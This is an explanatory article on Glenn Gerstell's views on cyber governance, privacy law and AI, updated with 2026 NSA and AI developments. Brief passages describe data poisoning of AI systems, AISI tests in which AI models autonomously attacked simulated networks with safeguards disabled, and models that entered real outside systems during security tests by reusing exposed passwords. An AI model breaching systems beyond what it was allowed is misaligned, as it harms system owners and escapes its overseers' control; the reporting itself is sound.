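# Glenn Gerstell on AI, cyber threats and national security governance

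## Gerstell's career and his speeches as NSA general counsel

Glenn S. Gerstell is an American lawyer who was general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA) from August 2015 to January 2020. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. Since leaving, he has written and spoken on technology and security as a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington. He mainly argues that digital technology changes faster than government can adapt, and that power over data and security is passing to private companies. He treats AI as one of several such technologies that strain existing institutions. He developed much of this argument in speeches on hacking and privacy while still in office, before he had much to say about AI.

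Before joining the NSA, Gerstell spent almost 40 years at the law firm Milbank, where he focused on the telecommunications industry and managed the Washington, Singapore and Hong Kong offices, according to CSIS's *Glenn S. Gerstell*. The National Press Club's *Glenn Gerstell, Former NSA General Counsel* says he also served on the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the White House and the Department of Homeland Security. When the NSA announced his appointment, its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, said this background would bring "a fresh perspective" (NSA, 2015).

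The NSA has two missions. It gathers signals intelligence on foreign targets by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. It also defends "national security systems", which are all classified government networks and the unclassified ones that intelligence work or critical military missions depend on. These include the Pentagon's networks and the president's nuclear command communications. Gerstell has always defended combining the two missions, arguing that people who watch foreign hackers at work know best what defenders should expect.

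The general counsel is the agency's chief lawyer and must ensure that both missions comply with the Constitution and the statutes. Much of the job is more ordinary legal work. In ACC Docket's *What Does it Take to Lead NSA's Legal Team?*, an interview for company lawyers that he gave after leaving, Gerstell mentioned patents, corporate matters and litigation, and said that his staff grew from 55 lawyers to over 100 during his tenure. His team spent much of its time negotiating agreement among federal agencies, which partly explains the speeches that follow. He also praised a "culture of compliance" at the NSA and thought it might be the most heavily regulated entity on earth. He was responsible for compliance himself, though, and no one in the interview challenged his assessment.

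The NSA answered most questions with "no comment" until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents on its surveillance programmes, including its bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Its officials then had to start explaining themselves, as Gerstell did in October 2016 at Columbia Law School, where he had studied. According to the school's *A Transparent Top Secret Organization?*, he argued that the more the agency could disclose of surveillance court orders and presidential directives, the better the public would understand its mission and its limits. The moderator, the law professor Matthew Waxman, observed that espionage often means breaking the law of the country where it takes place, and asked about encryption. Gerstell agreed that terrorists' use of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, hindered the agency. The openness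 he described covered rules more than operations, so outsiders would still have to rely on the NSA's own account of what it did.

### Who protects which American networks

Most of Gerstell's proposals start from how the United States divides responsibility for defending its computers. The NSA has authority over national security systems and approves the standards and equipment they use, but enforcement is firmer inside the Pentagon than in other departments that own such systems. The Department of Homeland Security looks after the civilian government's networks, today through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but it acts more as an adviser, and each department does much of the work itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the security standards that civilian agencies must follow, and the FBI investigates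 cybercrimes.

According to Gerstell, no federal body has meaningful authority to regulate, police or defend private networks in general, so companies defend themselves. Several agencies have limited authority. The Federal Trade Commission acts on consumer data, the Securities and Exchange Commission on stock exchanges and brokers, and the Secret Service on crime against banks.

Part of this division is deliberate. In *The NSA General Counsel's Proposal for a Moonshot* (2019), Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity at Tufts University, traces it to 1965, when the government gave NIST's predecessor the job of setting computer standards for civilian agencies. Congress confirmed the choice in 1987, over the NSA's objections. Companies around the world now use NIST's cryptographic standards voluntarily, and Landau thinks they do so because NIST neither regulates them nor belongs to the intelligence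 community.

### The Duke speech: one agency for cybersecurity

Gerstell argued for changing all this in a keynote at Duke Law School on 25 February 2017, published as the NSA's *Confronting the Cybersecurity Challenge* (2017). He began by explaining that criminals, spies and vandals all have reason to try hacking because the tools are cheap, the rewards are large and the chance of getting caught is small. He expected attackers to move on from stealing data to deleting or altering it, and thought alteration was worse because the victim might not notice. He cited a CSIS estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy $140 billion a year, against about $90 billion for the worldwide cost of terrorism in 2015, but warned that the two were not really equivalent.

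Gerstell then turned to who should organise the defence. He counted six federal cybersecurity centres, run by Homeland Security, the FBI, the Director of National Intelligence, the Defense Department, the military's Cyber Command and the NSA. Oversight in Congress was just as dispersed. Companies had little reason to fill the gap. A firm that delays a product to make it secure loses ground to a competitor that doesn't, and customers can rarely tell which product is more secure. He said that if foreigners physically attacked dozens of Target stores at once, nobody would expect the stores' security guards to repel them.

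Gerstell was most concrete about delay, explaining that one agency could help another only after a formal request, several layers of approval and a decision on who would pay. He compared this to a householder with a fire who must call the county water office, which asks the fire department, which waits for the mayor's consent and the treasury's money before sending an engine. Four months earlier, according to Nextgov's *NSA Defense Chief Imagines a Cyber Response Without Borders* (2016), his colleague Curtis Dukes, who ran the NSA's defence of national security systems, had said that the paperwork to bring NSA investigators to a breached civilian agency could take days or even a week.

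Gerstell proposed a new lead department or agency for cybersecurity. He judged it by two standards he found in nearly every earlier study: integration, where each body knows its role and does not duplicate another's, and agility, where someone has the authority and money to act at once. He cited Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which replaced four separate bodies and is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Victims of attacks in Britain had been getting conflicting advice from different offices, and a teenager's break-in at the telecoms company TalkTalk had become a national event. To calm fears about a spy agency in this role, the centre published its threat data and kept most of its building open to outside experts.

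He conceded that a single agency would lose the knowledge each department has of its own field, and that the creation of Homeland Security had shown how painful it can be to set up a new bureaucracy. Someone would have to decide whether the agency could police other departments' networks or even shut them down. It would need control of a common budget, and congressional committees would have to give up jurisdiction. The most sensitive question was whether to put the agency inside the NSA. He called the idea worth exploring but acknowledged public concern about surveillance and about software flaws that the government discovers and might keep secret for its own use. At a minimum, he wanted the NSA to have a "special relationship" with the new agency. He said he was not asking for new surveillance powers.

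The British example was weak evidence in 2017, because the Queen had officially opened the centre that same month (RUSI, 2019) and it had no results to show. The three advocates of a merger, Gerstell, Dukes and Keith Alexander, had also all made their case from inside the NSA or after running it. Alexander, a former director, told a Senate committee at about the same time that the existing system was not working. *Calls for Cyber Reorganization* (Grischkan, 2017) reports that witnesses at that hearing from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, agreed on the need for integration but preferred a coordinating body to a complete restructuring.

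Two objections are more fundamental. According to a commentary in CyberScoop, cybersecurity is at once a military, diplomatic, economic and law-enforcement matter, and too much a part of each agency's own work for one department to absorb. Gerstell had accepted that premise but thought the gains in speed were worth the loss, though he offered no way to measure either. Landau, responding to a later essay of his, objected that after Snowden, visible NSA involvement would reduce trust in American technology and make it harder to sell abroad. Her objection is relevant even to the mildest form of the Duke proposal, because Gerstell thought the link to foreign intelligence was the most important advantage of unifying.

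The federal government chose coordination over a single department. In testimony published by the House Oversight Democrats, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up in 2019, recommended a national cyber director in the White House and a stronger CISA. President Biden picked the first director in 2021. According to a more recent commentary in DefenseScoop, jurisdictions are still unclear, missions overlap and CISA lacks enough authority to compel private companies. Gerstell's description of the problem has therefore held up well, though nobody can say whether a single department would have done better.

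### The 2018 speeches: from organisation to privacy

By the following spring he had stopped pressing for a single department. In a speech of 9 April 2018, the NSA's *How We Need to Prepare for a Global Cyber Pandemic* (2018), he considered which functions of cyberdefence belonged in one place. He thought setting standards and educating users were good candidates for centralising, but that criminal investigation should stay with the FBI. Central monitoring of every federal network was probably too big a job, in his view, so he suggested central visibility with local control. This position is better argued than the one he took at Duke, because it recognises that a merger might help some tasks and harm others.

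Six weeks later he gave a speech on privacy law, *Failing to Keep Pace* (NSA, 2018). He opened with the ransomware attack that had locked up the city of Atlanta's computers in March. The attackers wanted about $51,000; the city had reportedly already spent over $2 million on recovery, and police officers were writing reports by hand. Gerstell argued that society had come to depend on connected technology without deciding how much of it to accept or on what terms. He said law and custom had caught up with cars, radio and electricity within a few decades.

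The history of the car supports this comparison less than he suggested. Congress did not authorise federal safety standards for cars until 1966, long after ownership had become common. The commercial internet was only about 25 years old when he spoke.

His legal argument is stronger. American privacy law grew out of the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and sets the conditions for warrants. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone was not a search because the agents had only listened. It reversed itself in 1967, in a case about a bugged phone booth. In 1979 it ruled that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. Courts can decide only the case in front of them, so each ruling depends on the device involved and gives little guidance about the next device. Gerstell argued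 that negligence law doesn't have this problem, because a principle from a railway accident also applies to quite different accidents.

The amendment also restrains only the government, so an agency may need a warrant for information that a company can sell with few limits. Europe, by contrast, was about to apply its General Data Protection Regulation to companies, with fines of up to 4 per cent of annual worldwide income. Gerstell warned that American firms would have to follow foreign rules if the United States wrote none of its own. He raised several possible remedies: stricter consent rules, low-tech backups in some industries, and a review of connected products before sale, modelled on drug approval. He endorsed none of them and left open whether industry could address the problems without regulation.

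Soon afterwards the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter*, a case on mobile-phone location records that Gerstell had discussed in May. The Court required a warrant for seven days or more of such records and called its decision narrow. Gerstell told the American Bar Association on 1 November that the nine justices' five separate opinions proved the case-by-case method was failing (Kahn 2018, *Speech of NSA General Counsel Glenn Gerstell to 2018 ABA National Security*). The ruling can also support the view that the method works, since the Court declined to extend the rule on dialled numbers to a far more revealing technology.

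He thought Congress had done no better. A 1986 statute gave weaker protection to emails stored for more than 180 days, which no longer makes sense because people now keep everything, whereas providers then rarely stored emails that long. He suggested that protection might instead depend more on how sensitive the information is and less on how or where someone collects it. Medical records would get more protection, and the time, length and parties of a phone call would get less. He said he was not specifically advocating this and sought no loss of privacy. But the NSA had collected such call records in bulk before Snowden's disclosures, and a critic could fairly ask who decides what counts as sensitive, since call records can also reveal a medical condition.

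### What he kept and what he gave up

Centralisation is the idea Gerstell has returned to most. At Duke he presented the NSA's 2016 merger of its defensive and intelligence teams as a model. The agency evidently found that merging the teams was not enough, because in September 2019 he promoted a new Cybersecurity Directorate within the NSA, saying in Nextgov's *NSA* (2019) that the agency needed "one integrated focal point" for work then dispersed across it. In January 2020 he was still asking for "greater centralization" across government, according to C4ISRNET's *Here are the NSA general counsel's cybersecurity warnings* (2020), and by then he listed AI among the technologies widening the threat.

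The proposal had changed by March 2022, when he wrote in the *New York Times* days after Russia invaded Ukraine. AlterNet's *Cybersecurity expert* (2022) quotes the article at length. He now wanted a "centralized regulator" focused mainly on companies. He also made a new argument against the complaint that every industry is different. Almost all of them run Windows, macOS or Linux, he said, often with the same business software, so they share the same weaknesses. He still held up Britain as a model and added Canada and Australia. Five years after Duke, he still thought it too early to judge fully how well such consolidation had worked.

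His concern about what companies know also lasted, and it became a theme of his 2019 *New York Times* essay on the digital revolution. But he did not keep to his assurance about surveillance. In April 2021, after Russian hackers had used software from the company SolarWinds to enter American networks, he proposed new legal authority for domestic monitoring. He told Zetter, in *Mind the Gap*, that the NSA's responsibility ended once foreign traffic reached US networks, and that the FBI could not get a warrant fast enough to follow it. The Washington Times (2021) reported that he wanted the monitoring to be limited in time and used only for cybersecurity, with any other information deleted unless it was evidence of a federal crime. At Duke he had hinted that more monitoring might be an "inevitable byproduct" of confronting the threat, but he had been careful not to ask for it. The NSA's director,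 General Paul Nakasone, told senators that the agency was not seeking such powers. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, counted Gerstell among the current and former officials who had answered the hack with a "favorite, all-purpose" proposal, more surveillance.

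## Whether government can keep up with digital technology and AI

Gerstell brought these concerns together in *I Work for N.S.A. We Cannot Afford to Lose the Digital Revolution*, a long *New York Times* essay published on 10 September 2019, four months before he left the NSA. The essay opens in the agency's windowless operations centre, which officials had staffed continuously for 46 years. Gerstell wrote that the people on watch might have half an hour to act if North Korea launched a missile at Los Angeles, but would have no time to warn of a cyberattack on the power grid, because nobody can detect one until it happens.

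Gerstell expected the digital revolution to have four consequences for the agencies that protect the country. Technology will change faster than government can adapt to it. States, businesses and individuals will live with constant cyberconflict. Companies will gain so much economic and political power from the large amounts of data they hold that their relationship with government will change fundamentally. And the internet may undermine the legitimacy of democratic institutions, which would make everything else harder to deal with. He called the essay "more of a sketch than a finished painting" and left most of the solutions to others.

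### Why he thinks agencies will fall behind

Gerstell began with the time a society has to adjust to new technology, returning to his 2018 comparison with older technologies that spread more slowly, such as the car. About seventy years passed between the first useful cars and serious, mandatory safety features in the late 1960s. When he wrote, Facebook had been part of ordinary life for about a dozen years, and governments already had to decide whether to regulate hateful posts and foreign election propaganda on it. In her reply to the essay, Landau drew the same contrast with earlier changes. She wrote that farming took between a century and a millennium to replace hunting and gathering, and that the first Industrial Revolution took about 100 years.

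Gerstell's figure of seventy years for government to regulate the car is more accurate than the few decades he gave in his 2018 speech, but it doesn't quite support his conclusion. Government may have taken much longer than it needed. If regulators were that slow with a technology that spread slowly, the speed of modern technology can't be the whole reason they lag behind. His forecast could still be right, since a government that took seventy years to deal with cars will probably struggle to deal with social media in twelve.

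After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the intelligence agencies changed direction fairly quickly because the threat was immediate and specific. With digital technology there is "no specific forcing event", only a trend, so Gerstell expected democracies to notice that they had spent too little only once a crisis came. A country that neglects its roads can catch up later if it finds the money, but he doubted that this would work for technology that keeps moving. The United States was spending roughly $60 billion a year on intelligence, and he thought the figure might have to rise significantly, though he also called it futile to believe the country could "spend our way to success".

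Money would not help without people who understood the technology, and Gerstell thought a lack of them might be the real limit. Many of the government's experts on Russian and Chinese forces had joined in the Reagan years, and others had developed their skills after 2001. Many were about to retire or had already left for industry. Their successors would need to understand AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology, and companies wanted the same recruits. He suggested that culture also played a part, since people who wanted a mission used to look to public service, but many younger ones now believed they could change the world from a technology company.

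Figures from 2026 are consistent with this. Paul Nakasone, who directed the NSA from 2018 to 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, told a conference in October that the average age in the government's national security workforce is 47. Only 10 per cent are younger than 30, and 13.5 per cent could retire immediately. Otto (2026) adds in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* that federal cybersecurity staff could face significant pay cuts. Without comparable figures for 2019, we can't tell from these figures whether the problem has grown.

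Richard Danzig, Navy secretary under President Clinton, independently reached a similar view of the institutions. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025, he discussed how slow adaptation and a bias towards the present leave the national security establishment unprepared for AI.

### Power passing to companies

Gerstell called the shift of power towards companies the "inescapable product" of three things: every business is now a target for hackers, businesses hold most of the new data, and China's technology goals involve private firms directly. He thought that the most powerful computing and the most sophisticated work on algorithms had probably already moved to universities and to companies such as Google and Amazon. He said government still led in some fields, including nuclear energy and cryptography.

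His best examples concern data. The larger antivirus companies have sensors in their clients' networks around the world, and he said they know more about the state of those networks at any moment than any government agency does. Satellite companies had ended the monopoly on overhead imagery once held by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses it for the government. He expected the same to happen with information about where people go, what they buy and whom they talk to.

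Gerstell moved quickly from the claim that companies hold data to the claim that they hold power, but a government that knows less than a company can still compel it to hand over records or forbid it to sell a product. In the comments under Schneier on Security's *NSA on the Future of National Cybersecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier explained the shift in power differently. He wrote that government had been unwilling to regulate technology and that corporations had expanded into the vacuum. If he is right, the shift is at least partly a political choice that Congress could reverse. Schneier preferred several centres of power, including the press and non-profit groups, that keep watch on one another.

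Gerstell argued that China pursues its strategic goals through government and business together, whereas Americans treat strategy as the federal government's job and leave companies free to pursue profit. China also gathers its citizens' personal data, from iris scans to DNA, in a central databank. He rejected that model as "antithetical to our values", but wrote that American agencies would need "some access" to the data companies hold, or risk becoming irrelevant. His description of Chinese firms still has support from Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, who says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* that Alibaba and Tencent operate under significant government oversight and legal obligations. Perez thinks outsiders can't see enough of China's unreleased models to know how much this helps the companies technically.

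Gerstell's own answer was a narrower role for the agencies. They would do what government does better than anyone else, or what only government can do, and companies would bear more of the burden elsewhere. He then listed some measures the country might consider:

- closer coordination between government and companies on strategic goals, such as building a quantum computer
- a requirement that companies share proprietary data and technology with the government where it is directly relevant to national security
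- a duty to tell the government the details of cyber incidents
- a national service obligation, or some other arrangement, to supply the government with technical experts

He said he was not advocating any of them. Congress later passed a law, in 2022, that directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks.

Landau accepted most of Gerstell's diagnosis. She agreed that companies can't hold off a determined and capable state, that the government lacks people who combine technical and intelligence expertise, and that the Fourth Amendment needs rethinking. But she took his call for collaboration as a proposal for the intelligence community, rather than a civilian agency, to run cybersecurity for the civilian sector, and she disagreed with that "profoundly".

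The essay doesn't contain that proposal. Gerstell wrote that he was "not advocating any particular approach (much less suggesting greater surveillance powers)", and he brought up Britain's integrated cyber centres only to ask whether American business and politics would accept them. But shortly before that disclaimer, he did recommend that companies "should have a greater responsibility" to collect and retain data and to make it available to the government, with safeguards, for national security purposes. This would give agencies more information about people, whether or not anyone called it a new power. Landau also had reason to be suspicious, because Gerstell had said at Duke that putting a national cybersecurity agency inside the NSA was worth exploring.

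Landau's point about privacy is harder to answer. Gerstell asked what privacy still means when Amazon, Google and Facebook already know so much about everyone, and said the balance needed recalibrating without saying in which direction. Landau quoted Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor's observation that people now reveal a great deal to companies in the course of mundane tasks, and thought Sotomayor would treat this as a reason for more legal protection against government access. Landau was less persuasive about who should help companies instead. She wanted a civilian agency to do it, but conceded that NIST's budget was too small and that Homeland Security and the FBI had not been up to the task.

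### What the essay was for

Some readers were more interested in why the NSA had let its top lawyer publish the essay than in what it said. On his blog, Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier called it extraordinary "less for its contents and more for the speaker", because the agency doesn't usually make public predictions or comment on social trends. He knew how hard it would be to get the text approved, and wondered whether it was meant to prepare the way for a policy, a law or a budget request. The journalist Charlie Warzel, whom Schneier quoted, summed up the message as "please give us money" and counted eight uses of "resources" and 11 of "investment".

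This criticism is partly fair, because Gerstell suggested a larger intelligence budget while working for an agency that would have received part of it. But he also proposed that companies take over an increasing share of the agency's mission, which an agency seeking funds would be unlikely to do. His motive has little bearing on whether he was right about the pace of change.

The essay soon reached people with influence over AI policy. Emails obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, show that Katharina McFarland, a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, sent it round the day after publication. Congress had set up the commission to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired it, replied to his fellow members that he was impressed with the "depth of argument" and that "a lot of this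 applies to us". His reply doesn't show that the essay influenced the commission. The list of recipients is more significant, because it includes Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The government had sought advice on AI from executives and scientists in the industry that Gerstell thought was gaining power over government.

### What he has said about AI

Only a few paragraphs of the essay discuss AI. Gerstell presented it first as a tool for finding threats in large amounts of data. Connected devices and faster mobile networks would produce more data than analysts could ever read, he argued, so the agencies would have to rely heavily on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples.

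He also predicted that setting norms for AI would be "even more fraught with difficulty" than the long disputes over the Fourth Amendment and electronic surveillance, because he expected AI to play a part in decisions in almost every area of personal and working life. He added that AI could do harm if people failed to understand it, even if nobody misused it. The two disputes have turned out to be less separate than he implied. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues that using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in foreign intelligence surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties, which would make the older dispute harder too.

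His main technical worry was data poisoning, in which an adversary feeds false information to an AI system to corrupt or defeat it. He gave the example of causing a driverless car to ignore a stop sign. Specialists now mostly use the term for tampering with a system's training data. Altering the sign itself can fool a trained system without changing it, and requires different defences. Gerstell's wording covers both kinds of attack. Intelligence agencies have particular reason to worry about either, because much of their data comes from people who want to mislead them.

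Gerstell asked whether leaders might go to war more readily if autonomous weapons let them risk machines instead of soldiers. He also asked whether machines might fight one another, physically or in cyberspace, at a level short of full war. He did not answer either question. Both possibilities would lower the threshold for conflict, though the second might also let governments clash without killing anyone.

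Gerstell returned to the subject in *Preparing Today for Tomorrow's AI Wars*, his review of *Algorithms of Armageddon*, a 2024 book on AI and future wars by two former US naval officers, George Galdorisi and Sam Tangredi. By then he thought the drone war in Ukraine showed that machine-on-machine warfare with little or no human intervention in real time was "already upon us". That doesn't settle the question he had asked in 2019, because people started that war and brought in the machines later.

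Gerstell agreed with the book's main point, that Americans and their leaders need to understand the risks of military AI better and must act to keep the country's lead in it. He noticed an ambivalence in the book, which deliberately frightens readers about what AI weapons could do but also calls for building more of them. He called this a dilemma for democracies to discuss and resolve, and did not try to resolve it himself.

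The authors' preferred remedy was a global treaty that would limit the first use of AI weapons and require human control over lethal ones. Gerstell judged it "laudable, but unlikely, or at least distant". He gave no reasons of his own, but he reproduced a list of the book's conclusions, and two of them imply that such a treaty would fail: there will be no global consensus on AI, and arms control treaties cannot effectively constrain it.

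Gerstell disagreed more openly with the authors' view that Silicon Valley technology companies were ambivalent about defence, which he called "a bit dated or at least exaggerated". Investors were eagerly backing start-ups that wanted to sell to the Pentagon, and larger companies had become less reluctant to work with it, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. He also pointed to new federal support for chip-making, the slow reform of Pentagon purchasing and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

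Relations with the companies have also been strained. In March 2026 the NSA's first chief risk officer wrote that recent friction between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic recalled the "painful chasm" that opened after Snowden's leaks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, published the article as *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026). Gerstell was right about start-ups and investors, but probably too quick to treat the larger companies' reluctance as over. He seems to have said nothing in public about AI in 2025 or 2026, and the newest items on his CSIS page concern TikTok and the rule of law.

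### The NSA and AI in 2026

Seven years after Gerstell's essay, the NSA is moving in the direction he described. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency's cybersecurity chief expected AI to make tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". The official was describing a future gain, though the agency may already have more advanced tools that it keeps secret. Its public position is close to what Gerstell recommended in 2019.

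The NSA is also reorganising. Matishak (2026) reports in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, is replacing the existing directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. In early September he gave the agency 30 days to make the changes, and the centres are due to be fully working by January 2027. Anonymous sources told Matishak that the leadership knows such speed will "break things".

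This is fast for a large bureaucracy, though the NSA's record with reorganisations is poor. Its last one on this scale was the 2016 merger of offensive and defensive teams, which Gerstell had cited as a model at Duke. Matishak reports that current and former officials now consider the merger a failure that added to the confusion. The agency also abandoned a later plan, begun around the start of Trump's second term. Nakasone called the new overhaul "probably necessary" but said everything depended on how the agency carried it out.

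The best evidence against Gerstell's pessimism comes from the Pentagon, which launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform for generative AI, 54 days after the order to build it. About six months later the platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 per cent of the defence workforce, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). The government can evidently get a new tool to its staff quickly when it wants to. But wide use doesn't show that staff work better with the tool, and The Cipher Brief reports that armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield.

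Gerstell's argument about companies has held up better, at least on technology. The NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in the government's new testing programme, but the programme is voluntary and the deputy director did not say which companies take part. Robert Dees, a retired Army general, objects altogether to this kind of dependence on companies, arguing in *A retired general’s warning* (2026) that America can't fight an AI arms race with technology it doesn't control.

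Even the government's lead in cryptography, which Gerstell thought it still had, is now in some doubt. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The news alarmed the agency, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA may have known some of the mathematics already, but it apparently did not know how close the companies had come.

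Gerstell feared that the agencies might become marginal, but the same report gives reason to doubt that they have. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. He names no sources for these claims. If they are accurate, the government can still hold back technology that the companies own. In 2019 Gerstell raised the idea of a legal requirement to share technology with the government, with safeguards. The arrangement VandeHei describes operates largely in secret, so outsiders can't easily check what safeguards it has.

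## Cyberattacks, code-breaking and Chinese technology

The second consequence Gerstell expected from the digital revolution was "incessant, relentless and omnipresent cyberconflict". The armed forces were already used to this. He thought the bigger change would come in civilian life, where medical implants, driverless cars and food-safety sensors were going online and giving attackers more targets.

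He wrote that about 40 states could carry out cyberattacks, and he expected sophisticated tools to spread to every state and to common criminals. He thought most states would keep to spying, theft, election meddling and planting malware for later use, none of which governments treat as an act of war. But he saw no guarantee that all states would be so careful, or that anything would deter criminals. North Korea already hacked with relative impunity, partly because other countries feared how it might retaliate. He asked readers to imagine a dozen more countries, gangs or terrorist groups in the same position.

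Governments had responded with sanctions, prosecutions and some hacking of their own. Gerstell called these measures essential but said they had not stopped the attacks. He expected the problem to get worse before it got better. Improvement would come mainly from resilience and stronger defences, whose full benefit "may be a decade away". Until then, people would have to accept hacking as a lasting condition.

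His claim about deterrence is hard to test, because nobody can count the attacks that a threat of punishment prevented. China's commercial hackers are one example that supports it. In February 2024 someone leaked internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese company that broke into foreign networks for the country's police and intelligence services. Gerstell wrote about China's private hackers in Barron's the following month. A year later the US Justice Department charged eight I-Soon employees. Prosecutors said the company hacked some victims on government orders and others on its own initiative, hoping to sell what it stole. Such firms blur the essay's distinction between states and criminals, and their staff can avoid an American trial by staying in China.

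### AI systems as attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models had successfully attacked the hardest network the institute had built.

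The institute and a security firm had spent five months on this network, which followed many best practices and had no intentional way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of $168 and 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

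The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with these models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had planned.

Reports of real attacks are less dramatic. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen one. Attackers had combined software meant for testing defences with cheap AI models, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using one of these tools. The NCSC found nothing new in the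 weaknesses the attackers exploited, and said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This is close to the spread of tools that Gerstell predicted, and it will probably continue. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays the same, criminals could have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, with safeguards that are easy to remove. But AISI cautioned that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, the NCSC's advice may be less reassuring, because the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into already had many best practices in place.

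The attackers in Gerstell's forecast were people with better tools. He did not foresee that an AI system might carry out the whole attack. He came close when he asked whether machines might fight one another in cyberspace, and he warned that the agencies were poorly placed to understand how adversaries might use AI. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. None of the companies meant to attack those systems. Sanctions and prosecutions can't deter an attack that no person or government decided to make, so these incidents are a further reason to rely on defence.

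His emphasis on resilience is now common among officials. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the alliance told executives that having security controls was "not enough" unless they worked in a real incident. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Britain's NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed in *Cyber chief* (2026).

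Gerstell's ten-year estimate runs to 2029. If the NCSC is right that good practice would stop nearly all current attacks, most of the resilience he hoped for was already available, but organisations had not paid for it. His estimate therefore looks optimistic, since better technology alone won't persuade them to pay.

### Secret code-breaking

Gerstell's most dramatic prediction concerned encryption, much of which relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In the widely used RSA system, the key's owner multiplies two large primes, p and q, and publishes the product, n. Anyone can encrypt a message with n, but decrypting it requires a private key that only someone who knows p and q can work out. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover p and q from a large enough n in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative, relies on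 a different problem of the same kind. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently.

Gerstell thought it more likely than not that China or the United States would build a working quantum computer before the middle of the century. He argued that a country that could secretly use one to break encryption would find its advantage much easier to exploit than a nuclear monopoly like the one the United States once had. It could do so for years, because its rivals would not know that their weapons systems and bank transfers were vulnerable. It could also read their old messages, since a spy agency can store encrypted traffic until it is able to decrypt it. The main difficulty would be acting on what it learned without revealing the secret, a problem Britain faced when it was reading German Enigma messages in the Second World War.

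He probably overstated the effect when he wrote that such a power could make the loser's military capabilities "almost irrelevant". Quantum computers pose much less danger to ciphers such as AES, in which both sides already share a secret key, and armed forces can distribute those keys in advance.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attack by a large quantum computer. The agency was responding to discoveries that it said AI companies had reported, which affected some systems now in use. Gerstell had described adversaries stockpiling encrypted data, and the NSA said they were "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later, according to the text in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

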